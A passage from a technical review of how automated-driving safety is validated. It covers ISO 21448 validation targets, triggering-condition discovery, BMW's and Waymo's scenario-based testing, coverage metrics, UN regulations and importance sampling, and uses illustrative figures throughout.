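*A*(H) is the acceptable rate of harm and *R*(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour, here false braking. The other three factors are the chances that someone is exposed to the behaviour, that an exposed person cannot control the situation, and that the resulting crash is severe enough to count. The developer chooses *A*(H), estimates the three probabilities and solves for *R*(HB). The figures below are invented for illustration.

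| Factor | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Acceptable rate of injury from false braking, *A*(H) | 1 per 100 million hours |
| Another vehicle is close behind, *P*(E given HB) | 10% |
| Its driver fails to avoid a crash, *P*(C given E) | 10% |
| The crash injures somebody, *P*(S given C) | 1% |
| Allowed rate of false braking, *R*(HB) | 1 per 10,000 hours |

One false braking in 10,000 injures somebody, so the limit on false brakings can be 10,000 times the limit on injuries. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 hours of driving (1.5 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h) without a false braking would show with 95% confidence that the car meets the false-braking limit. Testing the injury limit directly would take 300 million hours.

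The three probabilities account for most of the reduction in the validation target, so errors in them can change it substantially. If each is twice the assumed value, the allowed rate falls by a factor of eight and the target rises to 240,000 hours.

Putze objects that the annex takes these probabilities as known from field data and handles the conditional ones badly. For example, suppose another vehicle is close behind for 10% of ordinary driving, but the false brakings happen mostly in dense traffic, where the figure is 50%. A car could then pass the 30,000-hour test and still injure people at five times the acceptable rate. *P*(C | E) also leaves out how hard the car brakes, which affects whether the driver behind can stop.

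She also objects that the formula assumes each hazardous behaviour leads to one kind of harm, when swerving to avoid falling ice can lead to at least three. ISO notes that a developer may need more than one validation target to satisfy a single criterion, which partly answers her objection, but it does not explain how to divide the criterion among the targets.

Putze's alternative starts further back, with the triggering condition *T*. For every chain from trigger to behaviour *B*, hazardous event *E*, harm *H* and severity *S*, it multiplies

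*P*(T) × *P*(B | T) × *P*(E | B, T) × *P*(H | E, B, T) × *P*(S | H, E, B, T)

and then adds up the chains. Each factor now depends on everything that came before it, which removes the problem with dense traffic. But the developer needs evidence for each factor, and Putze's comparison of sources shows a gap. Proving grounds and simulation can show how the car reacts to a trigger, and traffic data can show how often that reaction becomes a hazardous event. She marks none of the three as a source for *P*(T), the frequency of the trigger itself.

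The cruder formula handles unknown scenarios better. An endurance run records every false braking, including those caused by triggers nobody has thought of, so *R*(HB) covers unknown triggers as long as the driving is representative. Putze's sum includes only listed triggers. A developer could reasonably use her method to estimate the risk from area 2 and the endurance run to bound the risk from area 3.

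### Why the experts' list stays incomplete

The search for triggering conditions depends heavily on what experts can think of. The standard suggests techniques such as cause trees and gives experts a starting list of scenario factors, which it does not claim is exhaustive. A study at Bosch shows that a careful first attempt can fall far short.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues studied a car with four lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). Experts first drew a causal diagram of why the perception system misses objects. The causes included objects partly hidden behind others, objects cut off at the edge of the view, and reflections, which depend on the road surface and the light, and therefore on the weather. The researchers used 80% of their recordings to estimate how much each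 cause mattered. They then searched the remaining 20% for scenes with a greater number of improbable observations than the diagram could account for.

For missed objects, the experts reviewed 62 of these odd scenes. They suggested a new trigger in 33 and found no explanation in the other 29. Traffic density and vehicle size came up most often, 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer came up five times. When the researchers added traffic density to the diagram, the number of odd scenes fell by about 25%. Traffic density seemed to affect both how often objects were hidden and how often the system missed them.

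The experts had overlooked traffic density, an ordinary factor. They had suggested that it mattered whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving, but they dropped this cause when the test showed that the data did not support it. Including it raised the number of odd scenes by 29%.

Adee and colleagues accept that the improved diagram may still be incomplete. Traffic density might be a proxy for some unidentified third factor, and the 29 unexplained scenes might have causes that the experts could not see. The recordings contained 199,645 data points from motorways but only 863 from cities, too few to tell whether city driving made a difference. The researchers had no labels for cars on trailers, so they could not test that idea. The method also cannot find a trigger that never appeared in the recordings, because such a trigger could not have produced an odd scene.

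This kind of check is still worth doing because it lets experts examine a small set of scenes, around 3% of the test data, instead of thousands. It improves the catalogue but does not measure what the catalogue still lacks.

### Is there enough guidance?

Some criticism of ISO 21448 concerns its vocabulary. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) traces how the standard's definitions build on one another and finds that ambiguities in a few terms carry over into the definitions of "risk", "hazard" and even "safety of the intended functionality". The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "hazardous behaviour", but its list of definitions has no entry for hazardous behaviour.

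Validation targets are based on counts of hazardous behaviours, so the definition of the term affects the results. If a car rolls past a school bus on an empty road, one company might count it and another might not, and the second would report fewer hazardous behaviours for the same endurance run. Putze proposes defining hazardous behaviour as any behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, which would include rolling past the bus on an empty road.

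Birkemeyer and colleagues ask whether existing methods can generate the test scenarios that the standard calls for. They collected 892 articles published before 2023 and narrowed them to 159 relevant ones. They derived two requirements from the standard. The scenarios should cover the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios.

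They concluded that no existing technique meets both. Methods based on recorded traffic produce realistic scenarios but are limited by what the recordings contain. Optimisation methods search for scenarios in which a particular car performs badly, but they can keep finding similar scenarios and miss worse problems elsewhere. Combinational methods, which assemble scenarios systematically from small building blocks, explore more widely but do not search specifically for dangerous scenarios. None of the automated approaches covered everything a real road might contain, and the omissions included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

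The reviewers' more basic complaint is that the standard has no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are and how likely each is. Without one, they argue, a manufacturer cannot tell when the residual risk is low enough for release. They had the same difficulty in their review and had to use their own judgement to decide which scenarios counted as hazardous or known.

The complaint is partly unfair. Nobody can count unidentified scenarios, and any count would depend, like a count of triggers, on how finely engineers divide them. A developer can estimate or limit the combined rate at which unknown hazards occur, and the standard's test concerns that likelihood. The reviewers concede that existing methods can cover a restricted domain. The missing guidance is therefore a bigger problem for a robotaxi in a busy city than for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams.

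Werling and colleagues have a narrower complaint, based on experience. For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for its components. But it is vague about how to do this, and it mentions the statistical methods they consider essential without going into detail. They also dislike having separate standards for faults and insufficiencies, because engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent. The standard justifies the separation on the grounds that the two problems need different measures. Werling and colleagues agree that the measures differ but reply that much of the development work is the same.

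The standard may be vague partly because it covers everything from emergency braking to fully driverless cars. ISO describes it as a "general argument framework" with guidance, which may be enough for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that the system meets that limit. Without a driver watching the road, the allowed failure rate is far too low to test this way.

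Work on a revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* confirms that a second edition will replace the 2022 one. The project had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026, and ISO's description of the project's scope still opened with the same words as before. Drafts for public comment come later in ISO's process, so developers have only the 2022 text to follow for now.

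### How BMW filled the gaps

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can look away from the road but must take over when asked. Werling and colleagues, who include BMW staff and outside engineers, describe the framework behind its development and regulatory approval. They chose their numerical examples for clarity rather than realism, so the figures illustrate the method and can't be taken as BMW's actual risk estimates.

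Engineers begin with a positive risk balance, which means the system must cause less harm than human drivers. In one example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of comparable driving, so the system must cause fewer than that, and a safety factor lowers the limit further. Engineers then list the hazard scenarios and give each a share of this limit.

For each scenario, developers can accept the risk, change the product or add a safety requirement. They accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, because it would cause only six severe injuries per 10 billion hours even if the car didn't react. They change the product by dropping a lane-changing function if it would need better sensors than those available. They add safety requirements for the remaining scenarios.

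One of these is a partly blocked lane. The vehicle ahead steers round a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the BMW behind suddenly has to deal with it. The budget leads to a test requirement as follows:

| Factor | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| How often the scenario occurs | once in 50 hours |
| Chance of a collision if the system does not react | 100% |
| Chance that the collision kills somebody | 10% |
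| Deaths per hour if the system never reacts | 2 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per hour allowed for this scenario | 1 in a billion |
| Allowed chance that the system fails to react | 1 in 2 million |

Werling and colleagues calculate that demonstrating the last figure would require about two million trials without a failure. They use a Bayesian average, (failures + 1)/(trials + 2). The stricter 3/*n* rule would require six million trials. Collecting even two million encounters would take 100 million hours of ordinary driving.

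BMW's answer is to have camera, radar and lidar each detect obstacles separately, and to brake if at least two of them detect one. Suppose that in 1,000 trials on a test track, the three sensors miss the obstacle zero, one and two times respectively. Their Bayesian average miss rates are then about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 in 100,000. This is still 22 times the allowed figure, but testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 trials to reach the same estimate.

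The assumption of independence is the weak point, as it was for Butler and Finelli's three versions of a program. An unknown triggering condition can defeat two sensors at once. If such a condition is present in one encounter in 10,000, the system fails at least once in 10,000 encounters, about nine times the estimate, yet there is a 90% chance that the condition would not appear in 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues take this danger seriously and note that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background.

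They therefore try to find shared causes by experiment. Experts list factors that might affect each sensor, and the team varies them on a test track. In one example with artificial data, the team varied four factors one at a time, in 100 runs, and the angle of the stopped car seemed to make no difference. When they tried all 16 combinations, in 96 runs, they found that the angle mattered a great deal at high speed. They knew the second result was right because the data were artificial. Varying one factor at a time can therefore miss a triggering condition, which can easily be a combination of factors that are each harmless alone.

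The team next simulates the remaining risk. It builds a network of probabilities from fleet data, track tests and accident statistics, then draws artificial encounters from it, each with its own speed, obstacle position and detection distances. The simulation calculates when two sensors have signalled for braking, the car's speed if it hits the obstacle, and the likelihood of an injury. For instance, a car travelling at 60 km/h that starts braking at 7 m/s² only 15 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 30 km/h. The network also has to include links between factors. Rain shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances, so a model that omits this link will underestimate the risk.

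In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters put the chance of severe or fatal injury at 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter, plus or minus about 1.1. The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, so about 11 such injuries would occur per 10 million hours. That is more than seven times the budget for all scenarios together, so the design fails.

Sensitivity analysis then shows that most of the risk comes from the car's speed when it meets the obstacle, and that more accurate braking control would hardly help. The fleet data show that cars tend to stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the team limits how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. They set the limit to keep the risk within the risk budget. Lowering the top speed instead would make the system much less useful. Like a walking-pace cap near large stationary vehicles, the limit on relative speed still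 helps if the sensors detect the obstacle late.

The framework supplies much of the method that its designers found missing from ISO 21448, but it helps much less with area 3, because the simulation adds up risk only from listed scenarios. Werling and colleagues say they know of no approach that can claim a complete list of hazards. They try to miss fewer by first listing only what affects the consequences of a hazardous behaviour and leaving its many possible causes for later. The narrow operating domain also helps, since the traffic-jam system in their examples does not operate in rain or at construction sites.

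Werling and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch whatever they have missed. For example, they describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every controlled stop that a car in the fleet initiates. If these stops cluster on one stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. The team would notice an unknown scenario in which the car detects a problem and stops. It would not learn from these stops about a scenario in which the car detects no problem and drives on, as it would past a stop arm it had failed to detect. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but they publish no figures.

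## Scenario catalogues and measures of their coverage

Any safety case that relies on tested scenarios is limited to the scenarios on a list, as BMW's simulation is. Developers usually respond by arguing that their list leaves out very little. The strength of that argument depends on how they build the list and what their coverage measures count.

### From crash records to test cases

Developers can build a catalogue from expert knowledge, by defining the elements of traffic and combining them, or from data, by sorting recorded driving into types. Expert catalogues may not resemble real traffic, as Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) point out in *The ConScenD Dataset*. Experts also cannot work through every combination, according to Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*.

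*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo combines the two approaches. Its engineers start with a vocabulary of road users, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They combine these and drop any combination that lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) or cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. They then compare the remaining combinations with American crash databases to see whether any known type of crash is missing. Police reports contain little about the moments before a crash, so the engineers also use recordings from dashcams, Waymo's own cars and studies of ordinary drivers. These recordings also provide realistic speeds and accelerations.

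An entry in the catalogue is still too vague to run as a test. The German research project PEGASUS introduced three levels of detail, which the invented school-bus company could use like this:

- Functional scenario: a car approaches a stopped school bus that has its stop arm out.
- Logical scenario: the car's speed is between 20 and 50 km/h, and the arm is turned between 0 and 90 degrees away from the car.
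- Concrete scenario: the speed is 35 km/h and the angle is 80 degrees.

Engineers must decide which parameters to vary. When Waymo tests a car pulling out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it varies speeds and the parked vehicles that block the view. It doesn't vary the number of lanes beyond the nearest one, because its engineers expect the same outcome with two lanes as with five. Whenever engineers leave a parameter fixed, they are claiming that their results also hold for the values they don't test.

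### How fast combinations multiply

With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*n* possible classes of scenario. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three features and therefore eight classes. A set of test drives that contains only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage. Twenty features would give more than a million classes. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking without a second lane, but removing them seldom makes the total manageable.

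Pairwise testing is a common compromise. Instead of testing every combination, engineers choose tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Suppose the school-bus company has four factors with three values each. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Stop arm | Light | View of the bus | Speed |
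|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face-on | noon | clear | 20 km/h |
| 2 | face-on | dusk | parked van in the way | 35 km/h |
| 3 | face-on | low sun | passing lorry in the way | 50 km/h |
| 4 | oblique | noon | parked van in the way | 50 km/h |
| 5 | oblique | dusk | passing lorry in the way | 20 km/h |
| 6 | oblique | low sun | clear | 35 km/h |
| 7 | edge-on | noon | passing lorry in the way | 35 km/h |
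| 8 | edge-on | dusk | clear | 50 km/h |
| 9 | edge-on | low sun | parked van in the way | 20 km/h |

If the car fails whenever the arm is edge-on and the sun is low, test 9 will reveal it. If the failure also requires a passing lorry, all nine tests will miss it, even though every pair of the three conditions appears in at least one test. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values and miss the other two-thirds.

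The savings grow with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 well-chosen tests include every pair of values. That would be enough to find a problem like the one in BMW's artificial data, where the angle of a stopped car mattered at high speed. But each pair may appear in only one test, so a car that misses an edge-on arm in low sun one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing that test. The tests also don't cover factors that nobody listed, such as traffic density, which was missing at first from the list in the Bosch study.

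### Inferring the untested from the tested

No catalogue contains every scenario, so developers and regulators also need a reason to expect good behaviour outside it. *Certification of AVs* (2020), a set of workshop slides from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives one. According to the slides, regulators could not write a track test for every system and every ODD, so manufacturers would simulate the relevant scenarios from a database. If coverage was sufficient, regulators could expect that "the system would react effectively in those remaining and unknown scenarios".

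The slides offer no evidence for this inference. It works only if the car behaves similarly in similar situations and the catalogue groups situations by what affects the car's behaviour.

Braking mostly meets the requirement that similar situations produce similar behaviour. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 8.8 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 10.7 metres from 44 km/h. If it passes a test at 40 km/h with five metres to spare, engineers can be fairly confident that it would also stop in time from 44 km/h, provided it starts braking just as promptly.

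Perception is harder to predict. A neural network might recognise a stop arm at 70 and 80 degrees but miss it at 75, and no law of physics limits how abruptly its output can change. If engineers test every 15 degrees and the car fails over a range of 5 degrees, the tests have a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) cites experiments by Mori and colleagues in which some ways of dividing a continuous range into discrete tests could not support a safety argument. It adds that those experiments dealt only with perception. The inference from tested values to the values between them is therefore more convincing for a car's response to an obstacle it has detected than for whether it will detect the obstacle.

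Researchers often sort traffic scenes into categories by the positions and speeds of vehicles, which are easy to record. Two scenes with identical positions and speeds then belong to the same category, even if one has low sun and a school bus stop arm and the other has neither. Tests in the second scene are poor evidence about the first.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimate that testing every possible appearance of every object could require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead tests perception separately and uses the results to argue that the car will respond in the same way to different versions of an object. This is better than relying on the catalogue alone, but it still depends on the perception tests including the right objects.

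### What coverage figures count

The simplest coverage measure for a logical scenario is the share of its parameter space that the tests cover. Suppose a car can approach a stopped bus at up to 60 km/h, but 90% of approaches are between 20 and 40 km/h. Tests spread across that range cover a third of the parameter space. If the developer weights coverage by exposure, the same tests cover 90%.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger, of the chipmaker Infineon, use exposure to decide where to test. They used recordings of traffic at one intersection and defined two logical scenarios, each with four parameters: another vehicle's speed, heading, position in its lane and time of arrival. An algorithm divided the recorded values into clusters, which were narrower where values were common, and chose one test value to represent each cluster. For the same precision, this method needed 83% fewer tests than spreading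 them evenly in one scenario and 76% fewer in the other.

They also propose accepting less coverage when each test represents a narrower range of values. In their example, a developer needs at least 93.3% coverage if their measure of this spread is 0.02. They call the measure "residual risk", but it reflects how coarsely the tests divide the parameter space, not how often the car crashes. They acknowledge that their criterion is not an accident probability.

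Weighting tests by exposure suits estimates of average performance, but it assigns the fewest tests to rare situations. Importance sampling tests rare situations more often and corrects for this afterwards. Even very high coverage can leave too much untested. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as one possible threshold. If tests covered 99.73% of the values of each of four independent parameters, about one encounter in 93 would still fall outside the tested range of at least one. BMW's illustrative target for a partly blocked lane was one failure in two million encounters. If the developer could assume nothing about untested encounters, coverage would have to reach 99.99995% to support that target. In practice, a developer would have to rely on the coverage inference for the untested encounters.

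Another kind of measure counts elements of the ODD. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and used 18 tags for details, such as the presence of a truck or a faster vehicle. They then counted examples of every tag in every category, up to a chosen number *n*:

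coverage = Σ min(*n*, examples of the tag in the category) / (*n* × tags × categories)

With *n* = 10, coverage was 100%. With *n* = 100, the reported counts give about 96.6%. This average doesn't show where the gaps are. When the car being studied merged into an occupied lane, there were only 13 examples of another vehicle changing lanes to the left and 15 to the right, although two vehicles changing lanes at once is an obvious crash risk. None of the 18 tags described the weather, the light or the road surface, so even full coverage would not show whether the data included a range of those conditions.

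De Gelder and colleagues also found that their categories described about 75% of the recorded time, and that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without any new data. They warn that using just two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", could also give 100% coverage while missing important information. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the categories and explains why they are detailed enough.

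### When new data stop adding new types

A developer can keep collecting data until new types of scenario stop appearing, instead of choosing a coverage threshold. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), working at a German university and the carmaker Audi, developed a version of this approach in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set.

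A neural network sorted three-second clips from highD into categories. The researchers then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many clips they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including the added one. They count a dataset of at least that size as complete for categories above the chosen frequency.

| Categories in the catalogue | Clips needed if the new type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
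|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

These are approximations, because the full calculation would have taken trillions of simulations and the researchers ran 100,000. The right-hand column is close to the result of the 3/*n* rule, by which about 300,000 clips give a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs once in 100,000.

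The left-hand column shows that the number of clips needed depends heavily on the number of categories. The researchers sorted 9,841 clips, which is more than twice as many as they needed with 64 categories to catch a type that occurs once in 1,000, but only a third of the number needed with 128. A single category that appeared once in the 9,841 clips could explain the jump, because the 3/*n* rule would then require about 29,500 clips. This agrees with the Good–Turing method, which treats categories seen exactly once as evidence of others not yet seen.

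A developer could pass the test by choosing broad categories, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. Finer categories described the clips more accurately but did not help the network predict lane changes. The researchers also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. "One in 1,000" therefore applies to the balanced clips, not to real motorway traffic.

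A more basic problem with using this method to find unknown scenarios is that the network assigns each clip to the nearest existing category, however far away that is. A clip of something entirely new would be placed in an existing category, and the catalogue would still look complete. Koopman (2023), in *Safety Case Considerations For Scenario-Based Assurance*, recommends tracking how often surprises arrive, as a proxy for the unsafe conditions that remain unknown. Tracking surprises is more useful, provided somebody checks whether the odd cases really are new.

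### A residual of 0.6%

Crash statistics appear to offer a direct estimate of what a catalogue leaves out. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety-case template for perception software. The template sets an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. This is the sum of a limit for each listed hazard and a residual limit for everything else. For the residual, the paper suggests using a typology of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. These scenarios account for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be the basis for the residual limit.

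Salay and colleagues state two assumptions: that data on crashes caused by humans apply to automated cars, and that only reported light-vehicle crashes need to be considered. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, while the template needs a probability, so the developer must multiply it by a crash rate. If automated cars have a different mix of crashes, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, and an automated fleet drives equally far:

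| | Crashes of listed types | Other crashes | Share of other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 994 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Fleet that avoids 90% of listed types only | 99.4 | 6 | 5.7% |
| The same fleet with ten times as many other crashes | 99.4 | 60 | 37.6% |

A developer who applied the human proportions to the fleet in the last row would expect 0.6 crashes of other types and get 60.

Kusano and colleagues assume that people will cut in and run red lights around automated cars much as they do now, so records of human crashes are a good guide to the conflicts that other people start. The records are a much weaker guide to the conflicts an automated car starts, because the car doesn't get drunk or look at a phone but may fail to recognise something that any driver would notice.

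Even if the 99.4% figure held for automated cars, it would describe types of crash, not their causes. If a car drove past an edge-on stop arm and hit a child, investigators could file the crash under an ordinary pedestrian type. The crash would then count as covered, although the developer had never considered its cause.

The template deals with such causes separately by dividing each hazard according to conditions that affect perception. Salay and colleagues worked through one example, in which a lidar-based detector has to notice a stopped car ahead. They divided scenes into "crowded" and "nominal", which covered everything else. The detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 nominal frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. Because there were so few crowded frames, crowded scenes then accounted for almost 90% of the calculated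 risk of misperception, even though the detector had done slightly better in them.

A crash required at least 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55 frames. Assuming that misses were independent, the researchers calculated that this would happen in at most about one in 10,000 approaches. They also cautiously assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At ten frames a second, their final limit is equivalent to about one crash every 126 hours. That rate would be far too high for a real car, but it is an upper limit from a demonstration.

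The weak premise here is that the detector's successive misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, the detector would fail in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. These failures would fall under a listed hazard in the nominal category, so the residual limit would not include them. The case study covered only one hazard and left the residual as an unknown, so nobody has yet shown that 0.6% works in a complete calculation.

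Other developers also measure coverage against human driving. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University and the driverless-car company Nuro, uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. Sensor data such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision help to pick out the video clips for people to label, so a car that rolled smoothly past a stop arm on an empty road might never be picked out.

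### Waymo's reference driver

In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo uses a catalogue to compare the car with a simulated human driver in urgent situations that somebody else has caused. The tests do not estimate how much risk lies outside the catalogue.

The reference driver is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict, a standard no real person meets. Engineers based its response times on recordings of human drivers. In each scenario, they simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the reference driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to another road user's mistake.

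Waymo compares the car with the reference driver over groups of scenarios, not in each scenario separately. It sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and also into two large groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver, so good results with vehicles can't offset bad results with pedestrians. Waymo also gives the reference driver faster responses when a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, which makes those tests harder to pass.

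Engineers concentrate on scenarios in which the reference driver can avoid a collision only if it responds quickly enough, because collisions that everyone or no one can avoid would not separate good drivers from bad ones. Most of the simulations use sensor data recorded on a test track. Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins to check that the simulator does not underestimate collisions.

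To prepare for San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with its catalogue from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Its cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians there. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crossing or somebody jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, and the car met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions for the car or the reference driver, so readers can't tell how large the margin was.

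Waymo's road testing provided a valuable check on the catalogue. Human safety drivers sometimes took control, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if they had not. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to another road user. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included.

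Waymo added scenarios for the missing events and concluded that the catalogue had already covered most of what its cars met. But a quarter is a lot to be missing from a catalogue that combined crash records, driving data, expert analysis and years of earlier testing. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.6% residual, because Waymo's scenarios are much more specific than crash types, and a typology might well have included most of the parking manoeuvres. It does show how much can be missing at the level of detail engineers use for testing. Kusano and colleagues report no second review with new events, which would have shown whether the additions closed the gap. They also reviewed only collisions, so the figures do not show whether the car did worse outside the catalogue than inside it.

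The tests deliberately leave out sensor failures and conflicts that the car causes, so driving past a stopped school bus would not normally be included. Waymo does not weight scenarios by frequency or use the results to estimate a crash rate. It looks for unknown problems with other methods, including running new software on large amounts of previously recorded driving. Waymo's published argument therefore depends less on the coverage inference than the argument in the ITU slides does.

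### What "reasonably foreseeable" leaves out

Regulators and standards bodies have adopted parts of this approach. Kusano and colleagues explain that ISO 34502, the 2022 standard for scenario-based testing on limited-access highways, offers two ways to set a safety objective. A developer can set a maximum rate for some hazardous behaviour, or require the car to prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. The standard also suggests dividing the scenario space into segments when there are too many combinations to test.

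The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets procedures and technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in four use cases, according to de Gelder and colleagues. The ITU slides give an early version of the UN rule, which says that an automated vehicle must not cause accidents that are "rationally foreseeable and preventable". Foreseeable scenarios would come from sources such as crash data, risk analysis and variation of key parameters, and a reference driver would determine which of the resulting accidents were preventable. The slides include no test for unforeseeable scenarios, so arguments about those scenarios need the coverage inference.

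The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 have two parts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a new UN Regulation and a new Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation, which has the number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Under both, a manufacturer must explain how it selects scenarios to "cover the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS will encounter", in the wording that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* gives. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

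This wording requires the manufacturer to explain its approach but does not set a level of coverage or say how to decide what is foreseeable. School buses, low sun and passing lorries are all foreseeable, and so, arguably, are all 81 combinations in the pairwise example. A manufacturer that tested nine of them could say it had covered every foreseeable condition, while a critic could reply that it had skipped 72 foreseeable situations. What is foreseeable may also depend on what a person knows. An engineer who knows that the detector struggles with thin objects could predict trouble with an edge-on stop arm, but someone who knew only the traffic might not.

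More detailed guidance may settle some of this. The UN working party has sent a draft to the forum for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

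Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed explanation, from April 2026, of how they should choose scenarios. Under the proposal, assessors may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and may use the manufacturer's safety concept and safety claims to decide what to test. Scenarios that the manufacturer did not choose are a fairer test of the coverage inference than its own catalogue. But if assessors choose them mainly from the manufacturer's documents, they may overlook the same situations the manufacturer did.

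## Simulation and sampling methods that make rare failures frequent

Even with a good catalogue, engineers have to measure failures that rarely happen. If the invented school-bus company's cars drive past two stopped buses in 100,000, a simulator that copies ordinary traffic will need about 50,000 encounters to produce one failure. With importance sampling, engineers make the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic so that failures happen more often, then correct the estimated failure rate for the change. Researchers developed this approach for automated cars in the 2010s and now use it on language models, where the rare event is a harmful answer.

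### How importance sampling works

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in ordinary traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. Engineers draw *n* scenarios from *g*, run them and calculate

P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *f*/*g* is a weight. If the altered traffic makes a scenario 5,000 times as common, a failure in that scenario counts as one 5,000th of a failure.

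Suppose one bus encounter in 10,000 combines an edge-on stop arm with low sun. The car drives past in 20% of these encounters and never fails in any others, so its true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated encounters, engineers would expect 0.02 failures. If they make the bad combination half of all encounters, 1,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the combination's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Its typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million encounters to be as precise.

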